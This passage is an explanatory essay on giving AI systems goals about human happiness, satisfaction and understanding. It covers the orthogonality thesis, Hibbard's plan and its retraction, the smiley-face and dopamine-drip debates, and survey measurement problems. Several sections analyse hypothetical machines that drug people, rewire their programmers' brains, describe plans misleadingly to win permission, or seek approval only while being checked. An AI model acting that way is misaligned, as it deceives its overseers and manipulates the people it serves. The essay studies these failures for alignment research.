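# Objectives about human mental states and the psychological knowledge they require

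## Goals about states of mind and the knowledge they call for

A mental-state objective is a goal whose success depends on what people feel, think or understand. A government that wants its citizens to be more satisfied with their lives has such a goal, and so does a teacher who wants a class to grasp fractions. Programmers also give machines such goals when they build a tutoring system to improve pupils' algebra or a chatbot to leave its users content. Nobody can observe these states directly, so a minister who wants to know how many citizens are satisfied has to ask them or watch what they do, and infer the rest.

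Here, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause, such as a person, an organisation or a machine. Its final goal is whatever it pursues as an end in itself. To choose well, it relies on a world model, which is its internal means of predicting what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. A doctor's world model, for example, covers how bodies respond to drugs. A poisoner could have the same model, because a world model contains no preferences.

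The target of a mental-state objective is the mental state that the goal exists to promote. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, such as a survey score or a thumbs-up. A goal has collapsed onto its proxy when an optimiser raises the proxy without raising the target. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, gives an early example. It imagines a machine that steers the future towards whatever its user specifies, with a button for the user to press if the result is upsetting. The machine avoids any future in which someone presses the button. A burning beam then kills the user just before he can press it, so the proxy, an unpressed button, is achieved even though the user is dead.

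### The orthogonality thesis

Most discussion of machines with unusual goals starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not the ends are sensible. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one Philippine island. Bostrom allowed some weak exceptions (a very dim system may lack the memory to hold a complicated motivation), and he warned that an agent could be possible but hard to build. The thesis remains a standard premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it as the lack of any guarantee that a very capable trained system will have any particular final goal, including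 human welfare.

The version of the orthogonality thesis that bears most on states of mind comes from Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article he edited with others for the reference site Arbital. It states the thesis as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." A goal is more tractable the easier it is to work out which actions would achieve it. In the weak form, if a goal such as making paperclips is tractable, at least one possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature. It has to estimate how high U, the function that scores outcomes, would be if it followed a given policy π, or plan of action, and it has to search for a π with a high estimate. According to the strong form, its thinking involves no difficulty beyond these two tasks.

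Yudkowsky supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out what to do, and we would not forget to eat while doing it. The payment would give us a motive without changing the engineering, so an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can do the same thinking without any distortion in its reasoning. A companion Arbital article, *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, explains that any large plan is a long chain of subgoals, each of which must avoid wrecking the ones above it. Most of the work is on subgoals far down the chain, such as laying rails for a cart of titanium, which takes much the same thought whether the final goal is "make paperclips" or "be rich".

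The test also identifies goals that are hard in themselves. No amount of money would help us make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero, or make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Yudkowsky attributes such failures to the goal, since a well-paid human would do no better than the agent.

Now change the offer. The aliens will pay a million dollars for every year that a human being lives happily. We would not be at a loss for a start: we would treat painful diseases and prevent early deaths. The trouble begins when the obvious work runs out. Does a year count if a drug keeps someone cheerful and indifferent to everything? Would the next billion do more good against loneliness or against bad sleep? A little notation shows where the difficulty sits. Let x stand for everything observable that follows from a policy π (incomes, illnesses, words, smiles)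 and H for the number of happy years. Then

E[H | π] = Σₓ P(x | π) · E[H | x, π].

P(x | π) is an ordinary prediction that a good world model can supply. E[H | x, π] is the inference from observable facts to feelings. The matching term for paperclips is trivial, since x already includes the number of clips. For happiness, this inference is most of the difficulty, and it depends on π as well as x because a smile after good news is better evidence of happiness than a smile after training in how to smile.

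In this version of the test, we would learn nothing from being paid for paperclips, because we can count them ourselves. But if we were paid for happy years, each deposit would show us that a particular year had counted, and statisticians could use the deposits to infer what happiness is and what produces it. An agent that simply wants people to be happy doesn't get this information. A fair test therefore has the aliens pay into a sealed account that we cannot inspect until the end. According to the strong form, the happiness-seeking agent could do as well as we would under those terms, or as well as a far more intelligent version of us would.

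### Three targets

"Happy" covers several states that call for different knowledge. The OECD (2025), whose guidelines many statistical offices follow, divides subjective well-being into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. Life evaluation is a person's reflective judgement of their life. The common example is life satisfaction, usually given as a number on a scale. Affect means feelings and emotional states, including felt happiness. Eudaimonia is a sense of worth, meaning and purpose. A teacher or a newspaper may want people to understand a subject, which is a goal outside this list. Felt happiness, life satisfaction and understanding are the three targets that recur in attempts to give machines a goal about minds.

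An agent with a goal about a mental state must know what the state is, how to detect it, what causes it, and how it behaves under conditions no one has lived in yet. A goal of making paperclips requires almost no knowledge of these kinds. People know what a paperclip is, can see one, and know how to bend wire, and a paperclip is still a paperclip when there are a billion of them.

Felt happiness is hard to define. An agent has to know whether pleasure and the absence of distress lie on one scale or two, and how to weigh an hour of joy against a week of mild contentment. Happiness can be detected only indirectly, by inference from evidence such as what people say and do. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* lists a person's internal experience of happiness among the kinds of data that are by nature impossible to acquire, which is too strong if it means that no such evidence exists. The causes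 of happiness can be studied by ordinary means, but only as reliably as happiness can be detected. For example, an experimenter who mistakes politeness for happiness will find the causes of politeness instead. Predictions about the effects of new policies are the least secure, because a powerful agent would consider policies with no precedent, such as giving people drugs from birth or having a machine arrange every hour of their day, and all the evidence about feelings comes from people who lived without them.

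Life satisfaction seems easier to measure, because it is a judgement that a person can report. Close to 90 per cent of OECD member states collect data on it in representative household surveys, and they have settled on a standard measure, though they still differ in how they measure affect. A shared question does not establish what mental state lies behind an answer, or whether one person's seven equals another's. A person's satisfaction may also rise either because her life improves or because she comes to expect less of it. A survey researcher can often treat shifting expectations as a nuisance to correct for. An agent that seeks high satisfaction could instead lower people's expectations, possibly with less effort than improving their lives, and it would need to know whether satisfaction produced this way still counts towards its goal.

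Understanding differs from both in that it depends on the world as well as the mind. On most accounts, someone who feels happy is happy for that moment, but someone who feels that she understands tides may be wrong about tides. The agent must therefore know the subject, the pupil, and how well the pupil's ideas match the subject. Understanding is in one respect easier to detect than feelings, since a teacher can set an unfamiliar problem and see whether the pupil solves it. But a pupil can also seem to understand by memorising or borrowing answers. Teachers know a good deal about what produces understanding, such as explanation, practice and correction, but they learned it mostly in classrooms where pupils had to do their own thinking. People who have had an expert machine to help them since early childhood have not yet grown up, so nobody can yet study how their understanding develops into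 adulthood.

### Knowing a state and having it as a goal

An agent with all this knowledge may still pursue the wrong thing. Imagine a machine whose world model contains one variable for how happy Ana is and another for the score she gives on a questionnaire. The machine predicts both accurately and knows when they diverge. If its goal is to raise the score, it will use what it knows about psychology to do so, and it will flatter or pressure Ana whenever that works better than improving her life. Learning more about her would make it better at raising the score. A machine that aimed at Ana's happiness but had a poor theory of what makes her happy would also serve her badly, but it would serve her better as it learned more.

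Writers on AI have often treated these failures as one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group associated with Yudkowsky, separated them in a 2017 technical agenda with an example from biology. People know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet they still use contraceptives. Similarly, a machine could understand exactly what its designers intended and have no inclination to do it.

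*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay from 2023, quotes that passage and places a third task between understanding human values and caring about them: specifying them, which means having a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. The essay's evidence was that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones in conversation about as well as an ordinary person. That was fair evidence that specification would be easier than MIRI had expected, and the essay does not infer from it that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes. The evidence is more limited for objectives about mental states. An ordinary person's judgement is enough to recognise that a rescue is poor if it leaves someone horribly burned, but it does not include the knowledge of feelings and their causes that even psychologists lack.

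*The Pointers Problem* addresses how a goal could refer to happiness by using latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers but never observes. Most of what people care about is latent for them. For example, they want others to be happy, not merely to look happy. An agent that serves this wish has to find whatever in its own world model corresponds to the happiness variable in theirs. Some variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, have no counterpart, even though someone may care about them. Trees are easier to match because they form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and any observer who wants to predict things will come to recognise it. Human happiness is surely closer to trees than to ghosts in this respect, but the word may cover several patterns. An agent with a finer model than ours would then have to be told which of them we meant.

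Some designs make the problem worse because they can only pursue proxies. Yudkowsky gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can be formulated to care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* describes producing unusual goals by joining a capable planner to a simple overseer that punishes the planner whenever the goal is not being met. The overseer must be able to tell whether the goal is being met, so Armstrong claims only that the method works for goals that are easy to check. If the goal were to make people happy, such an overseer would check proxies such as smiles or scores.

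### What a knowledge cost does to the thesis

The strong thesis can be true even though an agent that wants happy people must learn much that an agent that wants paperclips can ignore. The strong form compares humans whom the aliens pay for happy years with an agent that wants happy years for their own sake. They have the same goal for different reasons, and both need psychology to work out which policies would produce happy years. Yudkowsky counts the difficulty of that question as part of the goal's own tractability. A counterexample would have to be an agent that does worse than the paid humans because it wants the result for its own sake.

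He also limits which difficulties can be attributed to the goal. Tractability covers only the search for actions in the outside world, so if an agent had special trouble continuing to pursue U, that would count against the thesis. Some problems of reference therefore count against the thesis and others don't. If designers struggle to make a machine's goal refer to happiness instead of scores, the agent is hard to build, but this doesn't show that such an agent can't exist. But if the agent revises its own picture of the mind and can no longer tell which part of the new picture its goal was about, a defender of the strong thesis could not attribute the problem to ordinary ignorance of psychology.

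The thesis survives the knowledge cost because it promises so little about performance. To say that an agent is as tractable as its goal is to say that it will be bad at a goal that is hard. Armstrong builds the point into his own version, which covers only goals "of feasible complexity": an agent that needs five years each time it checks its goal cannot function. Happy years are nowhere near that extreme, but they are some way from paperclips. Arbital considers the possibility that a goal of human flourishing adds 5 per cent to the computing an agent must do, and replies that a competent agent would simply pay it. The figure is hypothetical, and the reply works for costs that computing can meet. Missing evidence about feelings is a different sort of cost, and an agent that guesses wrongly about them may work with great efficiency towards something nobody wanted. (Paul Christiano, an AI alignment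 researcher, has separate doubts about equal efficiency, which he raised in the comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*.)

How much extra psychology such a goal requires an agent to learn depends on how much it would learn anyway. A paperclip maximiser that has to buy steel, hire staff and avoid being switched off needs to predict what people will say and do, but it needs to know whether its staff are happy only where that affects their work. Knowledge is goal-specific if an agent needs it for its own final goal and would not need it for most others. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contains an objection to separating intelligence from values, which is that intelligence evolved in organisms that learn what they need to survive and flourish, so what they know already reflects what they value. This is a weak refutation of the thesis, because the history of organisms does not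 settle which designs are possible. It is a plausible account of learning, though, and it suggests that a world model an agent built for other purposes may contain few of the facts about feeling that a happiness maximiser needs. Yudkowsky answers a similar worry about curiosity by saying that an agent with no love of science will still do science once it sees that science is useful. Likewise, a happiness maximiser would see at once that psychology is useful, but it would still have to do the research, studying the same reports, faces and brains as everyone else.

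## Hibbard's plan for machines that value human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an early plan for giving machines human happiness as a goal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected machines far more intelligent than people within about a century and asked how to keep them safe. He did not trust rules like the ones Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, such as never injuring a human being, because rules are ambiguous and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Animals learn by pursuing what they find good and avoiding what they find bad, so he proposed giving machines a similar value, the happiness and prosperity of people.

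Under Hibbard's plan, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the trained recogniser permanently into more complex machines. It would supply their reward, the signal that a machine tries to increase in reinforcement learning. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness, so that they could value an action for its later effects.

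Hibbard warned against reducing the goal to one number, such as average happiness. He wanted machines to care as a mother does, valuing each child and attending most to whichever one needs her. If nine people have a happiness of 8 and a tenth has a happiness of 2, the average is 7.4, but the unhappy person's death would raise it to 8. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard (2006) also proposed counting the dead at the lowest possible value. If that value is 0, the death lowers the average to 7.2 instead.

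In the notation of the aliens' offer, a machine with this goal needs E[H | x, π], the inference from observable facts to feelings. Hibbard's plan replaces this inference with a recogniser r(x). Engineers would fit r to the faces and voices of people living ordinary lives, and r would then stay fixed whatever the machine later did or learned.

### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky criticised the plan in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling people would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a machine with enough power over matter could get far more reward by filling the galaxy with molecular smileys than by making people happy.

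He gave the argument at greater length in the essay *Magical Categories*. It retells a story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They used 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest, and the network then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake. When the Pentagon tried the network, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their own test missed this because the extra photographs had the same difference in weather.

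A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining sortings, so a learner with no built-in preference among them would have to see a label for every possible image before it knew which sorting its teachers meant. Every practical learner has such preferences, but they may differ from those of the people who label the pictures.

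In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley from a human face. He pointed out that even simple networks can learn that difference. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) could build a recogniser more accurate than human observers.

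In an email reply, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a machine is its code, rather than something that receives the code as instructions and can look them over and correct them. Early on, the machine cannot make molecular smileys, so its teachers never get the chance to mark one as a mistake. Once it can make them, the reward from trillions of smileys outweighs the teachers' frowns. He also distinguished discriminating from classifying. Discriminating between two pictures only requires detecting that they differ, which is easy. Classifying them as the designers would requires drawing the line in the same place as they do. A machine could detect every difference between a smiley and a smiling woman and still get the same reward from both.

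Hibbard replied that people largely agree about what counts as a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to identify human beings as they do. By then he had abandoned the permanent recogniser. In a design he published in 2004, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with it. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness recognised by the first. Yudkowsky thought this made no important difference, since the machine must also recognise agreement, and it could manufacture tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

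The two men were partly arguing about different machines. In the 2001 plan, "relatively simple machines" produce the recogniser and a much more capable machine inherits it unchanged, so a brilliant planner could have a crude source of reward. But Hibbard was defending a machine whose recogniser improves along with everything else, and the smiley objection is much weaker against that. The problem with a molecular smiley is factual, since nobody there is happy, and a recogniser with enough knowledge of minds would give it no score.

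*Magical Categories* gives another, seemingly stronger example, in which a machine with a flawless recogniser of human smiles wires people's faces into permanent smiles. But such a recogniser can still be poor at detecting happiness, and better knowledge of how faces relate to emotions would improve its ability to do so.

More knowledge would not settle every case. The essay mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a national dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support and so nobody had to decide. Happiness could raise similar questions. If a machine builds a tiny program with an enormous "happiness" counter, people might know what the program feels and still have to decide how much they care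 about it.

### The retraction

Hibbard never accepted the smiley objection, but he withdrew his plan six years later for a different reason. By 2008 he had restated the goal as the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds, which the machine would learn to recognise. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, a short note on his website, admitted that such a machine would increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He called this a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning and credited earlier descriptions of it to the computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He wrote that this error made the smiley argument moot.

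Hibbard's concession went further than Yudkowsky's smiley-face example required, because this error remains even if the recogniser is perfect. A person's satisfaction can be written as s(c, θ), where c stands for her circumstances and θ for her expectations, ambitions and tastes. Hibbard meant the machine to improve c, but a machine that maximises s can change θ instead. The recogniser would then correctly detect high satisfaction.

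In this hypothetical example, a woman is unhappy in a cramped flat, and a machine could do three things about it. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Action | How much she smiles | How satisfied she is | How she would rate the outcome today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire her face into a smile | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Give her a drug that removes her ambitions | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Find her a better home | 6 | 7 | 8 |

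A machine that counts smiles would wire her face into a smile. If it had a perfect measure of her satisfaction instead, it would give her the drug. Better knowledge of psychology therefore prevents the wiring, but it also helps the machine design the drug. The machine will look for a better home for her only if its designers change its goal.

Someone could deny that the drug is a mistake, because people often make themselves more content by changing what they want, through therapy, for example, or by giving up an old ambition. If satisfaction is all that matters, the method is irrelevant. Hibbard treated the result as plainly wrong, and most people would probably agree with him about a drug that nobody asked for. Measuring satisfaction again could not settle the disagreement, since both sides can accept that the woman ends up at 9.

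In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper from the same year as the retraction, Hibbard proposed judging possible futures by the values people hold now. A first agent learns a model of the world that includes a model of every living person. For safety, it only observes while many separate agents of human-level ability talk to people. A second agent then acts in the world. Before choosing, it lets its model of each person, as they are today, explore a simulation of a possible future and rate that future between 0 and 1.

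Hibbard made a small formal change to the naive version, which scores a future by u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)). Here z′ is the future state of the world, h_d(z′) is what has happened to person d by then, and u_d(z′) stands for the values d holds by then. The machine can raise this score by changing the values. Hibbard replaced u_d(z′) with u_d(z₀), the values d holds in the present state z₀, which no later action can alter. He also fixed the list of people whose ratings count, so that the machine could not raise the average by creating new people who are easy to please. A weighting gives more credit for raising a low rating than for raising a high one by the same amount.

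This removes the motive that Hibbard had identified, but predicting how someone would judge a life that nobody has yet lived takes much more knowledge than recognising that she is happy, which is what the 2001 plan required. It may also protect people's present values too much. A boy who hates music might give a rating of 0.2 to a future in which he loves the violin, although he would be glad of it as a man. In the 2012 design the machine periodically relearns people's values, so a change of mind counts once it has happened, but the boy's present rating still counts against giving him violin lessons. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, called it "an interesting question" how people today would value futures in which their values are changed, and left it open.

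### The dopamine drip

Two years after the retraction, Richard Loosemore of Wells College in New York State criticised all stories in which a machine harms people while making them happy. The title of his paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had written that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore set aside whether a drip would really make people happy. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable would understand that nobody meant this by "happiness".

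Loosemore argued that any very intelligent machine would know that its own reasoning is fallible. It would know that abstract concepts have blurred edges, that new information overturns old conclusions, and that limited computing power often cuts its reasoning short. If its programmers protested that the dopamine drip was a terrible idea, it would have strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". It could not coherently hold that doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes. He predicted that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer.

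Defenders of the drip scenario reply that the machine needs no such doctrine. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a response to Loosemore on the discussion site LessWrong, the machine would listen to the protests, understand them and conclude that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It would still pursue the goal because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want. Defenders add that programmers have to give the machine its goal while it is still too limited to grasp what they mean, and that its later understanding will not change the goal unless the original code makes it do so.

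The reply is right that a machine aware of its own fallibility has reason to recheck its conclusions. It might find that people build up a tolerance to the drug or die early. But if its goal is pleasure and the drip does produce pleasure, rechecking will confirm the plan. The programmers made the mistake when they chose the goal, and the machine can consistently acknowledge that mistake while still pursuing the goal.

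However, the reply shows only that a machine could understand the protest and ignore it. Whether a particular machine would do so depends on its design, and Loosemore had other designs in mind. In the one he preferred, many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy numerous weak constraints at once, so no single formula for happiness can determine the machine's behavior. He thought human minds work this way, and he counted the world's population of about seven billion people as working examples. These examples are not wholly reassuring, since people have often forced terrible things on others for their own good.

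He also proposed checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but warned that a machine that aims to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, asks why it would rewire them before asking whether it was allowed to. His objection is a good one if the machine has a rule to ask first and that rule outranks every other goal. Yudkowsky, however, was describing a machine that treats the check as a quantity to maximise, which repeats the error Hibbard retracted, with the programmers in place of the public. A strict rule is safer, though a machine could still obey it literally by describing its plan misleadingly and acting on the permission it gets.

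### Fixed criteria and instructions

Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer*, a brief unfinished article, outlines how such discussions tend to go. People first suggest that the machine should just maximise smiling faces, then pleasure, then happiness, then "true happiness", and finally that it should do what they mean. The earlier suggestions are all fixed criteria, whereas the machine has to interpret "do what I mean", which changes the effect a protest can have.

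Suppose a woman tells a machine to make people happy. The machine assigns a 95 per cent probability to her meaning pleasant feelings by any means, and 5 per cent to her meaning lives people would choose for themselves. It considers using a drip that produces pleasant feelings, which is worth 10 under the first meaning and −100 under the second. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the drip looks better than doing nothing. Then she protests. The probability that she would protest is 5 per cent if she meant pleasant feelings and 95 per cent if she meant chosen lives. By Bayes' rule, the two meanings are now equally likely, and the drip's expected value falls to −45. A machine whose fixed criterion is pleasant feelings would still score the drip at 10, even if it predicted her protest perfectly.

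Loosemore's conclusion therefore holds for machines that treat their goal as an instruction they must interpret, while his critics' conclusion holds for machines with a fixed criterion. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines of the first kind. Their only objective is to realise human preferences, but they start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard saw Russell's proposal as vindicating his own later design.

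If designers define what a speaker meant by an instruction as whatever she will say she meant when the machine asks her next year, the machine can spend the year changing her answer. Designers have to base the definition on the speaker as she was when she gave the instruction, much as Hibbard based his machine's goal on people's present values.

In 2006 no machine could take a sentence such as "make my uncle happy" and work out from context what a reasonable person would want done. Language models now do this routinely, for example by suggesting a visit to an uncle who is lonely. Their networks contain no explicit formula for happiness, which puts them closer to the design Loosemore favoured than to the logical machines he criticised. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Hibbard had argued that very intelligent machines would learn what people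 value, because human values are part of the world that the machines model. GPT-4's commonsense judgement about outcomes, reported in 2023, was evidence for this claim.

Language models also reverse the order of events that defenders of the drip scenario relied on. A model first learns from a huge amount of human writing, and its developers shape its behaviour afterwards, so they can use words it already understands. In a method called constitutional AI, Anthropic has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles, then trains the model on the results. The model's understanding of a word like "harmful" therefore helps determine its behaviour, which is close to what Loosemore wanted checking code to do.

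This makes it easier to tell a machine what people mean, but the caution in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still applies, and nothing guarantees that the machine will pursue what they mean. Developers judge their models largely by whether people approve of their behaviour, and a model that aimed only at approval could behave just as well while people could check it. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about Hibbard's machine, which would seem to work while it was too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers.

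Skill at interpreting requests doesn't eliminate the error that Hibbard retracted. If someone asks a model to help her uncle, the model can infer that she almost certainly doesn't want him drugged into contentment. But an official who asks for more satisfied citizens may never have considered whether lowering their expectations would count. In that case, a model can't infer her decision from her words, because she hasn't made one.

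## Surveys that ask people how satisfied they are

An official who wants more satisfied citizens would probably judge her success by a survey. A common question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) used it in its experiments. People answer with a whole number from 0 to 10, and statisticians publish the average. Suppose an agent's goal is to make that average as high as possible.

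To answer, a person has to think about her life, compare it with some standard and turn her verdict into a number. As with Hibbard's machine, s(c, θ) is her satisfaction, which depends on her circumstances c and on her expectations and tastes θ. Her answer r is then

r = g(s(c, θ)),

where g is her reporting function, the rule by which she converts a degree of satisfaction into a number. An agent that wants high answers can change g as well as c and θ, for example by persuading people that anyone who isn't in serious trouble ought to say 8. Their answers would then rise while their satisfaction stayed where it was, and the goal would have collapsed onto its proxy.

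Experience sampling and the Day Reconstruction Method measure how people feel rather than how they judge their lives. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments to report how they feel right then. In the Day Reconstruction Method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each one. A mother of small children might report tiredness and irritation at most prompts and still rate her life 9 out of 10. Her answers are consistent, because she can value a life that is often unpleasant from hour to hour. But an agent trying to improve her average mood may do different things for her than one trying to raise her life rating to a 10.

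### Felt and remembered pain

People also misremember how they felt. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard or an extended colonoscopy. In the extended one, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before. The patients reported their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10. Once the sedatives had worn off, they also rated their total discomfort by marking a 10-centimetre line.

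| | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the final minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Only the differences in final pain and remembered discomfort were statistically significant. The difference in return rates became significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

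The trial is not as strong evidence that people prefer more pain as its reputation suggests, because the extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average. An earlier experiment in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) isolates the effect better because everyone went through both versions. In one version, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found painful. Given a choice of which version to repeat, most people chose the longer one.

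In an invented example, a patient rates her pain in each minute of a four-minute procedure as 3, 5, 8 and 4. Her total is 20 and her average is 5. If the doctor adds two minutes at 1, her total rises to 22 but her average falls to about 3.7, and she will probably remember the procedure as milder. An agent that minimises total pain would stop after four minutes, one that minimises remembered pain would add the two minutes, and one that minimises average pain would keep going, since 50 extra minutes at 1 would bring the average down to 1.3.

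An agent has reason to care about the memory, which lasts for years and affects what patients do. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45 per cent came back for another, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it as the least bad. A patient who doesn't come back may miss the chance to have a cancer found and treated. But the patient still has to feel the extra minutes of pain, and an agent that cared only about memories could operate without an anaesthetic and then give a drug that erases the memory. Most people would want the agent to give some weight to both the memory and the experience. The agent can learn from psychology how much each added minute of mild pain improves the memory, but not how much improvement would justify the minute.

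The agent would also need to know when memory works this way. Psychologists call the pattern the peak-end rule, because people seem to judge an episode by its most intense moment and its ending, with little regard to how long it lasted. The rule is only a rough guide. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated more closely with average pain (0.56) than with worst pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33), though hardly at all with duration (0.10). *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* reports a randomised trial that added two easier minutes to an exercise test. The ending explained nothing about remembered breathlessness beyond what the peak explained. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarises research on whole days, which found that people's average feeling best predicts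 how they later judge the day, and that they largely ignore how it ended. None of these studies shows how people weigh the parts of a whole life when a survey researcher asks about it.

### The spacing of the answers

Even if everyone judged their lives perfectly, averaging the answers would require knowing how far apart the answers are. Suppose a survey offers the answers low, middle and high. In group A, half the people answer low and half answer high, while everyone in group B answers middle.

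| Scores for low, middle, high | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

All three scorings preserve the order of the answers, and the answers give no reason to prefer one scoring over another. An agent that could put a population into either condition would be indifferent under the first scoring, choose A under the second and choose B under the third. Whoever writes the scores into the agent's goal therefore makes this choice, perhaps without noticing.

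*The sad truth about happiness scales*, by the economists Bond and Lang (2019), made this problem famous. It shows when such answers can establish that one group is happier on average than another. Fabian et al. (2024) point out that the paper makes two arguments. The first is that answers give an order without distances, as in the table. The second is that people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. "Middle" covers a range, and the people in group B might all be near the bottom of it or all near the top. To be sure that A is happier on average without assuming anything about the distribution of happiness, a researcher would need to find nobody in A at low, nobody in B at high, and a share of A at high at least as large as the share of B at middle. Surveys of large groups almost never meet these conditions.

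Economists usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Say that group A has a mean μ of 1.0 and a variance σ² of 0.6, while group B has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.0. A leads. But the same answers fit equally well if we replace each person's happiness h with e^(ch), where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order and stretches the top of the scale. The mean of a group becomes

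exp(cμ + ½c²σ²),

so a wide spread now raises the mean. With c = 1, A's mean is e^1.3, or about 3.7, and B's is e^1.4, or about 4.1. B takes the lead at any c above 2(1.0 − 0.9)/(1.0 − 0.6) = 0.5. If A had the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale would reverse the ranking instead. Only exactly equal variances prevent a reversal, and no sample can prove that two variances are exactly equal.

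In an empirical appendix under the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) retested nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children, disability, age and unemployment. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. One was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that countries can grow richer without their people growing happier. In American data, average happiness fell slightly as national income rose, but the spread of happiness also narrowed. Stretching the bottom of the scale with c at about 0.68 removes the negative relationship. Producing a positive relationship that is significant at the 5 per cent level requires a much stronger stretch, with c at about 2.25.

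They also tested whether different groups share a reporting function, meaning that equally happy people in each group would give the same answer. The test works only when a survey offers at least four answer options, and they rejected a common function every time they ran it. The main American survey offers three, so nobody can tell from it whether men are happier than women or just more willing to call themselves happy.

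Lang therefore told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look beyond GDP, but should focus on suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. These are easier to count than satisfaction, and may well be better for a statistician describing a country. They would be dangerous as goals for a powerful agent, which could reduce suicide by locking people up. An agent needs to know about satisfaction precisely when it no longer matches the things that usually accompany it.

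### How people use the numbers

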